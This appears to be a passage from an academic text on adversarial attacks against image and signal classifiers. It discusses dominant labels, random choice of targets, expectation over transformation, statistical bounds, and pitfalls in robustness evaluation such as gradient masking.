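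The algorithm has no target label, but the errors it causes still favour certain labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added a universal perturbation of at most 10 of the 255 brightness steps to the ImageNet validation images, which changed GoogLeNet's output for 78.9 per cent of them. They then drew an arrow from each source label to the wrong label that most of its images received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster most pointed to a single label, which they call a dominant label. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a later paper with the same main title, found dominant labels again on a smaller collection of photographs. It also found that these errors tend to link labels from the same category, such as cat and dog.

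Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesize that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. The linear model provides a simpler possible explanation for why one perturbation would favour one label. If the logits are linear, adding a change δ to any image changes the logit for label i by the same amount, ∇z(i)·δ. The label whose logit increases most therefore gains on the others for every image, and a large enough δ would make it the predicted label for all of them. A small perturbation won't affect a real network as uniformly, so there can be several dominant labels.

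Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, measured how strong the effect is. They made universal perturbations by pushing each image's features, the numbers fed to the network's last layer, as far as possible from their original direction. Their loss doesn't use any label either. The table shows how often the most common label, and the three most common labels together, appeared on the altered images. On ImageNet, any one label would normally account for about 0.1 per cent of images.

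| Network | Most common label | Three most common |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 35.2% | 53.7% |
| ResNet50 | 51.2% | 82.8% |
| DeiT-B (a vision transformer) | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.2% | 83.7% |
| VGG19 | 93.5% | 94.3% |

Ye and colleagues also gave nine networks the perturbation without an image. Each network gave it the same label that dominated the altered images. This fits the linear account, in which the perturbation contributes the same thing to every image. Their own explanation is neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained network to give all images with the same label nearly identical features. If images differ little in their features, one change can move them all in the same direction. As evidence, they show that features cluster more tightly after the perturbation. But they group the altered images by the network's output rather than by their correct labels, and grouping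 by output would tighten the clusters anyway.

The dominant label depends on the network. It was "brain coral" for GoogLeNet and two related VGG networks, but the other six networks each had a different one. All nine classify ImageNet photographs, so nothing about pictures of brain coral makes that label easy to reach for every network.

An attacker can still reach other labels when one label is dominant. Ye and colleagues added a term for a chosen target to their loss and made universal perturbations for ten labels other than brain coral on VGG16. Each perturbation made the network assign the target label to 73 to 84 per cent of images, compared with 94 per cent for brain coral. An earlier method, DF-UAP, reached 91 per cent for brain coral, but its results for the other labels varied far more. It reached only 24 per cent for one label on which Ye and colleagues' method reached 77 per cent,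 so a label that seems hard to reach may be hard only for a particular attack.

A classifier can favour a few labels so strongly that a targeted attack fails. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) attacked a network that identifies a radio signal's modulation, the scheme by which the signal carries information. A transmitter might do this to hide from a jammer that looks for a particular scheme. Nobody looks at the signal, so the changes don't need to be invisible, but the intended receiver must still be able to decode it.

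Sandler and colleagues made targeted perturbations for each of the network's 24 labels in three ways: one perturbation for all signals, one for each source label, and one for each signal, using PGD. The perturbations shared between signals were far less effective at reaching their targets than those made for a single signal. Whatever the target, the shared perturbations pushed the output towards a small set of labels, mainly AM-DSB-SC (a form of amplitude modulation) and, to a lesser extent, 128 QAM.

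PGD was more successful, but it too reached some targets much more easily than others. Sandler and colleagues give 16 PSK, which encodes data in the phase of the signal, as an example of an easy target. They also found that inputs with some source labels were easier to move, such as those labeled BPSK, a simpler scheme of the same family. So some labels are easier to reach from many inputs even when the attacker fits the change to each input. But 16 PSK is not one of the dominant labels that the shared perturbations led to, so a list of dominant labels is an unreliable guide to which labels are easiest to reach with an ordinary targeted attack.

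### Predicting difficulty from meaning or from scores

Labels with similar meanings may be closer together. Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, argue that turning a horse into a camel should take a smaller change than turning it into a lizard, because horses and camels share more of the features that a classifier uses. To measure such distances on MNIST, they ran Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack between pairs of digits, using 100 images of each digit. They then chose one image to represent each digit, and report that its distances to the other digits resembled the averages. This is weak evidence that distance depends more on the pair of labels than on the individual image, because they had chosen each image for having distances close to the average.

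Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, tested the idea on ImageNet. For each source label, they chose as targets the other labels most and least similar to it in meaning, and attacked three networks with five methods. They measured similarity in four ways. One used the labels' positions in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. The other three used how close the embeddings of the labels' names were in the pretrained models BERT, TinyLLAMA and CLIP. The table gives the range of targeted success rates over the three networks when similarity was measured with CLIP.

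| Attack | Most similar label | Least similar label |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 12–27% | 0–1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 26–47% | 1–9% |
| SPSA (estimates gradients from outputs) | 20–36% | 0–1% |
| Iterated sign steps with momentum | 94–100% | 80–100% |
| PGD | 99–100% | 99–100% |

Similar labels were much easier to reach for the three weaker attacks, but the choice of label made almost no difference to PGD. Carlini and Wagner's attack is probably among the weaker ones here because Filus and Cruz-Duarte ran it with much less computation. The PGD results show only that both similar and distant labels were within the budget, and the distant ones may still have needed larger changes. Success rates alone don't measure this difference. In Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet results, success was 100 per cent for every kind of target while the L2 distortion rose sevenfold.

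Success depended more on whether the target label was similar or distant than on which source was used to measure similarity. For the most similar labels, the average success rate across all attacks and networks was 56 per cent with WordNet and 55 per cent with CLIP, and somewhat lower with BERT and TinyLLAMA. For the least similar labels, it was lowest with CLIP, at 39 per cent, and highest with WordNet, at 44 per cent. Filus and Cruz-Duarte attribute this to WordNet giving many distant labels the same similarity, which makes the choice among them partly arbitrary.

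A target chosen by the model's own scores, such as the runner-up or least likely label, can depend on a second object in the picture, the background or an error in the training labels. It also changes from one network to the next, whereas a table of similar labels stays the same. These are good reasons to choose targets by meaning when comparing networks, but they don't show that meaning predicts difficulty better. If a photograph of a dog also contains a tennis ball, "tennis ball" may well be easy to reach, and the model's score can reflect this. The similarity of the two words can't, because it doesn't depend on the photograph.

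Filus and Cruz-Duarte don't test their rule against scores. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* provides some indirect evidence. It examined the labels that adversarial examples received from a network not used to make them. In 71 per cent of cases, the new label was already among that network's five highest-scoring labels for the original image. One of those five is the correct label, so the other four, out of 999 wrong labels, accounted for most of the errors. The table compares the 71 per cent with the share of errors that stayed within the same group of animals.

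| Source group | Other labels in the group | New label in the same group | New label in the original top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, wild and domestic | 12 | 51.3% | 75.9% |
| Hoofed mammals | 16 | 44.3% | 71.6% |
| Reptiles | 35 | 62.8% | 75.2% |
| Birds | 58 | 71.4% | 71.3% |
| Dogs and their relatives | 129 | 84.6% | 75.7% |

For birds, the four labels chosen by score accounted for as many errors as the 58 chosen by meaning, and for smaller groups they accounted for more. Scores therefore seem to be the better predictor for an individual image. The two sets of labels overlap, because the highest-scoring wrong labels are often similar in meaning to the correct one. These errors show which labels images receive when any wrong label is acceptable. Someone choosing a hard target has to pick from the hundreds of labels with scores near zero, and the errors provide little evidence about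 those.

For these labels, the linear formula suggests looking at gradients as well as scores, because a score gives only the gap, not how fast an attacker can close it. Burkard and Lagesse describe an earlier measure of this kind by Papernot. It uses the first iteration of an attack that looks for pixels that raise the target's logit while lowering the others. That iteration predicted well how much distortion the full attack needed relative to how often it succeeded. The measure also takes rival labels into account, unlike the target's score or its similarity to the source label.

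## What a randomly drawn label shows about an attack

Some labels are much easier to reach than others, so an experimenter can make the same attack look strong or weak by choosing the target. This can happen without dishonesty, for example when a researcher tries several labels and publishes the most striking picture. Drawing the label at random keeps the outcome from influencing the choice, but a success with that label doesn't show how the attack would do on the others.

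### When the choice of label is unbiased

The choice of a target is unbiased if the experimenter draws it before the attack, uses the image only to exclude the correct label, ignores the classifier's scores and the outcome, and reports every failure. A target described as "random" may not meet all these conditions. For example, an experimenter might draw at random from the ten wrong labels with the highest scores, which are mostly easy targets. Carlini and Wagner avoid this in their average case by specifying a uniform draw from all the wrong labels.

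Szegedy and colleagues chose the photographs for their ostrich examples strictly at random and did not select among the results, but they used "ostrich" as the target for every photograph and give no reason for that choice. Choosing the photographs at random avoids a bias towards ones that are easy to turn into ostriches, but "ostrich" may still be an easy label, as "brain coral" was for some networks.

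A fixed rule also keeps the outcome from influencing the choice of target. In one illustration, Carlini and Wagner take the first test image of each digit and aim for the next digit, with 0 following 9. This uses every digit once as a target, but it covers only 10 of the 90 pairs of source and target, and those ten may not be typical. On ImageNet the same rule would be badly biased, because the usual numbering lists the dog breeds one after another and almost every dog would get another breed as its target.

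We also cannot treat the labels that an untargeted attack produces as randomly drawn. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an untargeted attack that passes ImageNet photographs through a small filter. When the filter had to keep the change small, 39.1 per cent of the successful examples against a ResNet network were classified as "window screen". When larger changes were allowed, the most common label was "swing", at 20.1 per cent. A uniform draw would give each label about 0.1 per cent.

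### The argument from random labels to other labels

Suppose an attack reaches 95 per cent of its random targets. To infer that it would do about as well on wrong labels in general, we need four premises:

1. The experimenter drew each target uniformly from the wrong labels.
2. The experimenter never replaced a target and counted every failure.
3. The labels on the classifier's list are representative of the labels we want to know about.
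4. The images are representative of the images we want to know about.

If all four hold, the targeted success rate is an unbiased estimate of how often the attack can force a random wrong label on a random image. This is the "random label" claim. The estimate's likely error depends on the number of independent draws.

Random targets are common in this field. For example, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses them to test defences. A test on photographs and solid objects is a good case for checking the premises, because one of its experiments draws many random labels and another draws only one.

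### Attacking many views at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, drew random targets in all their experiments, including one with a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labels "rifle" from most angles. They attacked Inception v3, the ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner also used, and wanted adversarial examples that survive a change of viewpoint, which ordinary ones often don't. *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), a post by LabSix, the research group behind the paper, shows an altered picture of a tabby cat that the network labels "guacamole". After a slight rotation, the network labels it "tabby cat" again.

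The method that Athalye and colleagues introduce, expectation over transformation (EOT), optimizes over many random views at once. Let g be a random change of view, such as a rotation, so that g(x′) is the picture the classifier receives. The attack looks for the x′ that maximizes the average, over all such changes g, of

log pₜ(g(x′)) − λ·d(g(x′), g(x)).

The first term is the log-probability of the target label in one view. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes the visible difference between the altered and original objects in the same view. The distance d is the L2 distance between colours, on a scale where equal distances look roughly equal to people. Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so at each step the attack draws a batch of views, computes the gradient for each and follows the mean gradient.

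To see what the averaging does, suppose that raising one pixel increases log pₜ at a rate of 4 in one view but lowers it at a rate of 3 in another. Raising a second pixel increases it at a rate of 1.5 in both. An attack on the first view alone would mainly change the first pixel, and the result would fail in the other view. Averaged over both views, the rates are 0.5 and 1.5, so EOT mainly changes the second pixel.

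For flat images, the random views include rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, changes in size, position and brightness, and added noise. For solid objects, the attacker controls the texture (the colours on the surface), and each view is a computer rendering from a random angle and distance. In any one pose, each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the attack can easily compute how a change to the texture affects the classifier's output. For the printed objects, Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise, varied lighting and the printer's colour errors.

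The table shows how often the network gave each kind of label. The first two rows are averages over all the targets.

| What they attacked | Random targets | Views per target | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images | 1 per image | 1,000 | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 10 virtual objects | 20 per object | 100 | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | "rifle" | 100 | 82% | 16% | 2% |
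| Printed baseball | "espresso" | 100 | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network's ordinary mistakes contribute almost nothing to the target column. It mislabelled 30 per cent of the views of the unaltered images but gave the randomly drawn label to only 0.01 per cent of them.

Many of the misses were related to the target label. After "rifle", the turtle's most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the network often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". The attack evidently moved the network's classification of these objects towards the labels that Athalye and colleagues had drawn, rather than towards the nearest wrong label. An attacker who wanted any firearm label would count some of these misses as successes.

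LabSix claimed in its post that the turtle is classified as a "rifle" at every viewpoint and the baseball as an "espresso" at every angle. But in 100 photographs of each object, the classifier failed to give the target label 18 times for the turtle and 41 times for the baseball.

### Shares of views and shares of targets

All of these percentages are shares of views, not of targets. In the image test the network classified a million pictures, but Athalye and colleagues drew only 1,000 targets. The turtle's 82 per cent comes from 100 photographs of one object with one target. More photographs would make that figure more precise but would give no information about other labels. The figure also depends on where the photographers stood. They walked around the objects and moved them up and down, and they avoid calling these viewpoints random.

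Suppose we count a target as reached when the network gives that label in more than half of the views. An average of 83.4 per cent could mean that every target appeared in about 83 per cent of its views, or that 167 of the 200 targets always appeared and 33 never did. The reported standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points rules out the second pattern, whose standard deviation would be about 37. Cantelli's inequality uses the mean and standard deviation to limit how many values can lie far below the mean. Here it implies that at most 59 targets fell short of a majority, so the attack reached at least 141 of the 200.

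For the images, an earlier version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) gives the lowest and highest shares instead of standard deviations. The averages for the altered images are the same in both versions, so the results are probably the same too. The lowest share was 80.1 per cent, so by the majority rule the attack reached all 1,000 random targets.

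Results for the virtual objects varied much more. The earlier version covered five of them, again with 20 targets each, and the share of views given the target label ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. For at least one pair of object and target, the label did not appear in any of the 100 views. Either no suitable texture exists for that pair or the attack failed to find it.

### What a run of successes rules out

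If an attack fails on a share q of random targets, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is large, such a run is unlikely. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of q at which the probability falls to 0.05:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n. The last column of the table gives it as a number of labels, assuming every failure comes from a label the attack can never reach.

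| Draws without a failure | Upper bound on the failure share | Out of 999 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 949 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 259 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |

The turtle belongs in the first row. Its target label, "rifle", was drawn at random, which answers any suspicion that the researchers chose such a striking label for effect or because the attack worked on it. The success is also good evidence against an attack that works on only a handful of labels. If just 1 per cent of labels were reachable, a random draw would pick one of them only 1 per cent of the time. But if half were reachable, the draw would succeed half the time, so this one success hardly distinguishes an attack that reaches half of the labels from one that reaches them all.

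The 1,000 images belong in the last row, and so does Carlini and Wagner's attack, which also reached a random target for every one of 1,000 ImageNet images. These runs are much better evidence about labels in general than the turtle is.

Szegedy and colleagues report the average distortion of the ostrich pictures for 64 examples. If the network labelled all 64 "ostrich", the same formula gives an upper bound of 4.6 per cent on the share of photographs that resist this label. The experiment gives no bound on the share of labels that resist the attack, because no label was drawn at random.

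### Why 200 targets are not always 200 cases

If the attack had reached all 200 targets for the virtual objects, the bound would be 1.5 per cent for those ten objects, where each draw of a label is a separate trial and 200 is the correct count. For objects in general, 200 is too high, because each object, such as the barrel or the baseball, accounts for 20 of the trials. An object's shape and how accurately the network classifies it from odd angles affect all 20 of its results, so an object that is unusually easy to disguise contributes 20 successes.

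Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of trials per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Here k is 20. With ρ = 0, the results for one object are unrelated, and all 200 trials count. With ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the 200 trials are equivalent to 69 independent ones. With ρ = 1, every target on an object gives the same result, so the 200 trials are equivalent to only ten, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 26 per cent even if every trial succeeded. Athalye and colleagues don't report results by object, so we can't calculate ρ for their experiment.

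The image test doesn't have this problem, because each image has its own target. If an experimenter can run only 200 attacks and wants to generalize to new objects, attacking 200 objects with one target each is more informative than attacking ten objects with 20 targets each.

### Checking the draw

Athalye and colleagues say they chose their targets at random but don't say that the draw was uniform. The examples they display are at least varied, and the targets for photographs in the 2017 version include "velvet", "tick", "African elephant" and "crossword puzzle". The researchers also exclude every correct label from the possible targets. This matters for the turtle because ImageNet has five turtle labels, and confusing two of them is only a small error.

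Replacing a target after a failed attack would undermine a random-target test, even if every draw were uniform, because it would hide the labels that are hard to reach. An attack that reaches half of all targets would succeed at least once in five independent attempts 97 per cent of the time. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) drew a random target for each image and, if the attack failed, drew another, attacking the same image up to five times to avoid difficult combinations of image and target. This suited their purpose of comparing images, and they counted any wrong label on a second network as a success.

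Athalye and colleagues appear to have included failed attacks in their results. For each pair of virtual object and target, they tried four values of the penalty weight λ and looked for one that produced the target label in more than 90 of 100 test views. If they had dropped the pairs that missed this threshold, the average in the final test should have been about 90 per cent or more, but it was 83.4 per cent. For the printed objects, readers have to trust that "rifle" and "espresso" were the first labels drawn and that no other prints went unreported.

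Tuning λ for each pair differs from redrawing the label because the target stays fixed. It still gives every target up to four attempts, so the 83.4 per cent describes an attack that includes this search, and a single λ for all pairs would probably have done worse. A white-box attacker could run the same search, since it needs only simulated views. The paper reports keeping the smallest λ that met the threshold, which is puzzling because a smaller penalty allows a larger change. "Smallest" may be a mistake for "largest". The attacks on the 1,000 images all used one fixed λ.

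None of these tests used a fixed perturbation budget, since λ only penalizes large changes without capping them. Some of the changes are noticeable, though Athalye and colleagues say the original object is always identifiable. The results therefore support the "random label" claim if "close" means that people would still recognize the object, but they don't support a claim about any particular ε.

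### Dog breeds and the list of labels

A uniform draw gives every label the same chance, so it picks subjects with many labels more often. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, counts 118 dog breeds among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, excluding wolves, foxes and wild dogs. An image of anything other than a dog therefore has an 11.8 per cent chance of getting a dog breed as its target. Of 20 random targets, two or three will typically be dog breeds, and the chance of at least one is 92 per cent.

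This results from how the organizers built the list. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how they drew it from a much larger collection, which had grown to 21,841 categories by 2014. In 2010 they picked categories at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321, partly to drop scenes such as "New Zealand beach" that have no clear location in a picture. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether classifiers could make fine distinctions.

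If we only want to know which labels an attacker can force on this classifier, the list is complete and the dog breeds are no problem. The breeds matter when we generalize to other kinds of objects or to classifiers with other lists. Suppose an attack on pictures that don't show dogs succeeds half the time for each dog breed and every time for any other label. The average over the 999 wrong labels is 94.1 per cent. If we count all the breeds as one label, "dog", with the same 50 per cent success rate, the average is 99.9 per cent. Both averages are correct, but they measure success over different sets of labels.

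Dog breeds could well be harder targets for an image of something else, because changes that raise the score for one breed probably raise the scores for many others, and the target's score has to exceed all of them. The 2017 version shows six randomly selected virtual objects, two of which have a dog breed as their target. The network's probability for "Bouvier des Flandres" on the turtle was 1, 6, 21 and 84 per cent in the four views shown, and for "Airedale" on a baseball it was 94, 6, 96 and 18 per cent. These probabilities vary widely between views, but so do those for a barrel with the target "guillotine", and there are too few views to tell whether dog breeds are harder targets.

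Drawing the target label at random largely avoids the confusions between breeds that make untargeted results on dog pictures so uninformative. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* counts 130 labels for dogs and their relatives, so for a picture with one of these labels, there is only a 12.9 per cent chance that the target will be another of them.

A random draw still sometimes picks a target similar to the true label. One of the photographs in the 2017 version is a tiger cat with the target "tiger", and it was not an especially easy case. In one of the four views shown, the network still gave "tiger cat" 59 per cent and "tiger" 22 per cent. Perhaps the features that make a picture look like a tiger also make it look like a striped cat, which would make it hard to raise the "tiger" score well above the other in every view.

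### Whether the images are typical

Athalye and colleagues used the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, which is as good as a random sample if the order of the images is unrelated to their difficulty. They kept images that the network already misclassified, whereas Carlini and Wagner used only correctly classified images, so the two experiments describe slightly different populations.

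Even random samples of this size can give different results. Ozbulak and colleagues started with 19,025 ImageNet images that seven networks all classified correctly. For about half of them, simple noise or a change of contrast made at least one network give the wrong label. When they drew random sets of 1,000 images, the success rate of attacks transferred from one network to another differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between sets. The typical difference would be much smaller, about two points between two random sets of 1,000 when the success rate is near 50 per cent. The choice of images should matter less in a white-box test, where almost every attempt succeeds.

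Athalye and colleagues chose their ten virtual objects from websites that offer 3D designs, rather than sampling them at random: a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi. This variety makes it unlikely that the method works only on one kind of object. But we cannot calculate how well it would work on an object with little surface to colour, such as a bicycle.

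### The average label and the hardest one

Even if all the premises hold, a uniform draw estimates how the attack does on the average target and is a poor way to find the hardest one. If each of 1,000 images gets one random target, about 37 per cent of ImageNet's labels will never be drawn. Suppose that exactly one of the 999 wrong labels is unreachable from every image. The chance of drawing it at least once is 2 per cent in 20 draws, 18 per cent in 200, 63 per cent in 1,000 and 95 per cent in about 3,000.

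*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) shows how much an average success rate can hide, though for a different kind of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker alters a classifier's training data so that the trained classifier gives a chosen wrong label to a chosen image. The experiment paired each of 100 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10 with all nine wrong labels and ran eight trials of each of the 900 combinations. The average success rate was 78.94 per cent, but 58.67 per cent of the combinations succeeded in every trial, while 17.44 per cent succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time. Drawing combinations at random would have estimated the average correctly without identifying the hard ones.

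Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measure the success of adversarial examples separately for each target label and report the worst case alongside the average. For each label, they use only images that don't belong to it and that the classifier doesn't already assign to it.

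## Why results on arbitrary labels are hard to interpret

Choosing the target at random removes one way to make an attack look more effective than it is, but the success rate still depends on how the experimenter scores each attempt and how much searching the attack does. Two papers that differ on these points can report very different percentages for the same classifier.

### One experiment, several percentages

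Suppose an experimenter attacks 1,000 images once each, with a random target for every image. The table shows an invented outcome.

| Classifier's label before the attack | Images | Target label after | Other wrong label after | Correct label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| Wrong | 200 | 120 | 80 | 0 |

The targeted success rate is 52 per cent over all the images and 50 per cent over the 800 that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. If any wrong label counts as a success, the rates rise to 84 and 80 per cent. A defender could just as correctly report that the attack missed the target label in 48 per cent of attempts, or that the classifier's accuracy under attack (its robust accuracy) was 16 per cent.

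When a classifier's ordinary accuracy is low, counting images it already misclassified can greatly raise an attack's apparent success rate. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested an ImageNet classifier that was right about 63.4 per cent of unaltered images and 27.6 per cent of attacked ones. It was therefore wrong about 72.4 per cent of the attacked images, but it had already been wrong about 36.6 per cent before the attack. The attack made the classifier misclassify 56 per cent of the images it had originally classified correctly.

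Counting unintended wrong labels matters most when an attack often misses its target. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) measures a targeted attack by the accuracy it leaves, so any wrong label counts for the attacker, even if it isn't the target. Even by this measure, random-target attacks lowered the accuracy of an undefended MNIST classifier by less than 3 per cent, while untargeted versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack left it below 1 per cent. The paper takes this as evidence in a dispute over which kind of attack is stronger. Much of that dispute is over what "stronger" means, since a targeted attack has the harder goal and so is more likely to fail, but proves more when it succeeds. The small drop in accuracy is also suspicious, and probably means that the random-target attacks searched badly, because Carlini and Wagner reached every random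 target on MNIST and each such success turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

### A fixed budget or the smallest change

An experimenter can report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed limit on the change to the input, or the smallest change that succeeds. Success is trivial when the change has no limit, so Carlini and colleagues advise reporting distortion, the size of the change, for unlimited attacks. They treat a success rate below 100 per cent for these attacks as a sign that the attack was applied incorrectly.

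The choice of distortion budget can reverse a comparison between two classifiers. Suppose an attack needs a distortion of 5 to change classifier A's label on any image, while for B it needs 2 on half of the images and 9 on the rest. A labels every image correctly under a budget of 3 but none under a budget of 6, while B labels half correctly under either budget. The mean distortion is 5 for A and 5.5 for B, which doesn't show that half of B's images are easy to attack.

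Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against budget, which avoids the problem. An attack that looks for the smallest change gives the whole curve from one run per image, because sorting the distances shows how many images fall within each budget. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports both accuracies and median distances, separately for targeted and untargeted attacks. If we count a failed attempt as an infinite distance, the median can include failures and remains finite as long as more than half of the attempts succeed, whereas a mean has to leave them out.

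Some robustness claims cannot be true. For example, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that budget.

### Steps, restarts and labels

The attacker also chooses the number of steps, their size, and the number of restarts (fresh runs from other random starting points). Carlini and colleagues argue that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, so a defence shouldn't depend on the difference. They suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million. They also report that using at least ten random starting points has proved effective.

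A large number of steps doesn't guarantee a strong attack. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) re-tested an MNIST classifier whose published accuracy was 89.62 per cent under PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts. Better tuning with the same number of steps and restarts lowered the accuracy to 89.03 per cent, and 360 times as much computation lowered it only to 88.21 per cent.

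Croce and Hein attribute part of the trouble to the fixed step size, which causes the loss to stop improving early. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models.

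The computation needed for a targeted attack grows in proportion to the number of labels tried. For 1,000 ImageNet images and 100 steps per attempt, trying all 999 wrong labels takes 99.9 million gradient computations before any restarts, compared with 900,000 for nine labels. Most experimenters therefore try only one or a few labels and don't test whether the others would have been easier or harder.

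### When an attack fails

When a targeted attack fails, an adversarial example for the target label may still exist that the search missed. A defence can cause such misses through gradient masking, which hides the gradients an attack would follow but doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

Multiplying every logit by 100 is enough to do this. The toy road-sign classifier has logits of 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield". After the multiplication, the highest logit is still the highest for every possible picture, so the classifier gives the same labels as before. But softmax now gives "speed limit" a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to 0 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the probability of "stop" rounds to 1. An untargeted cross-entropy attack therefore gives every logit gradient a weight of 0 and never moves.

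A targeted cross-entropy attack on the same classifier would still work, at least at the start, because its weights are +1 on "yield" and −1 on "stop". So a targeted attack can succeed where an untargeted one fails, even though its goal is harder.

Croce and Hein demonstrate the effect of scale on a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 81.30 per cent. PGD on the cross-entropy loss was ineffective because almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made the attack far more successful. They propose a loss that scaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio:

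−(z(y) − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

For the toy classifier, this ratio is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or −0.67, and multiplying the logits by 100 does not change it. A version for a target label t uses z(y) − z(t) as the numerator and adjusts the denominator. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 79.67 per cent under untargeted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 41.16 per cent under Auto-PGD with the targeted loss.

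Gradient masking can often be detected. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so Carlini and colleagues treat it as strong evidence of masking when a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient-based one. One defence tested by Croce and Hein shows this pattern. Its builders had reported 52.4 per cent accuracy under attack. The two Auto-PGD attacks reduced accuracy to 39.99 and 32.34 per cent, and a third gradient-based attack had no effect, but Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's scores, reduced it to 20.44 per cent.

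Occasionally a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robustness, which attacks cannot do. The most resistant MNIST classifier in Croce and Hein's study came with a proof that its accuracy could not fall below 93.32 per cent at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Their attacks reduced it to 93.96 per cent, so its true accuracy at that budget lies between the two.

### How the choice of label favours attack and defence

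The choice of target can make an attack look strong if the label is easy to reach, or a defence look strong if it is hard. Random targets are a compromise, but hitting them is better evidence for an attack than withstanding them is for a defence. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) explains that an attack that can produce a chosen label is stronger than one that can only produce some wrong label, so a defence that withstands only targeted attacks is weaker than one that prevents any wrong label. The single-step attack reached random ImageNet targets only 2 per cent of the time, so counting only target hits would make even the undefended Inception v3 look 98 per cent robust.

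A calculation shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that, for a defended ImageNet classifier, each of the 999 wrong labels is reachable with a probability of 0.2 per cent, independently of the others. A perfect attack on random targets then succeeds 0.2 per cent of the time, and the defence seems nearly flawless. But the probability that at least one wrong label is reachable is

1 − 0.998⁹⁹⁹ = 0.865.

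An attacker who accepts any error can therefore succeed on 86.5 per cent of images.

Much here depends on the independence assumption. A random-target rate of 0.2 per cent means only that images have about two reachable labels on average, and those labels can be distributed in many ways.

| How the reachable labels are distributed | Random-target success | Images with some reachable label |
|---|---|---|
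| Every wrong label for 0.2% of images, none for the rest | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| A 0.4% chance per label for half of the images, none for the rest | 0.2% | 49.1% |
| A 0.2% chance per label for every image | 0.2% | 86.5% |
| Exactly two labels for every image | 0.2% | 100% |

In real classifiers, successes are not independent. Some images are easy to push towards many labels, which concentrates the successes on few images and lowers the values in the last column. But some labels are much easier to reach than others, which raises those values.

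*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) shows how much success rates can differ between target labels. Its attacks on a CIFAR-100 network, made without access to that network, succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time for the target "bicycle" and 14.6 per cent for "road". If the two results were independent, at least one of these labels would work for 96.0 per cent of images. If both labels instead had the average rate of 55 per cent, at least one would work for only 79.7 per cent. We can't say in general which effect is larger, so no formula can convert a random-target result into an untargeted one.

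### Adversarial logit pairing

A 2018 dispute depended on several of these choices at once. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) wanted to defend ImageNet classifiers by adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated as it trains. They added a penalty on the distance between the logits for a clean image and those for its altered version, to encourage the network to treat the two alike.

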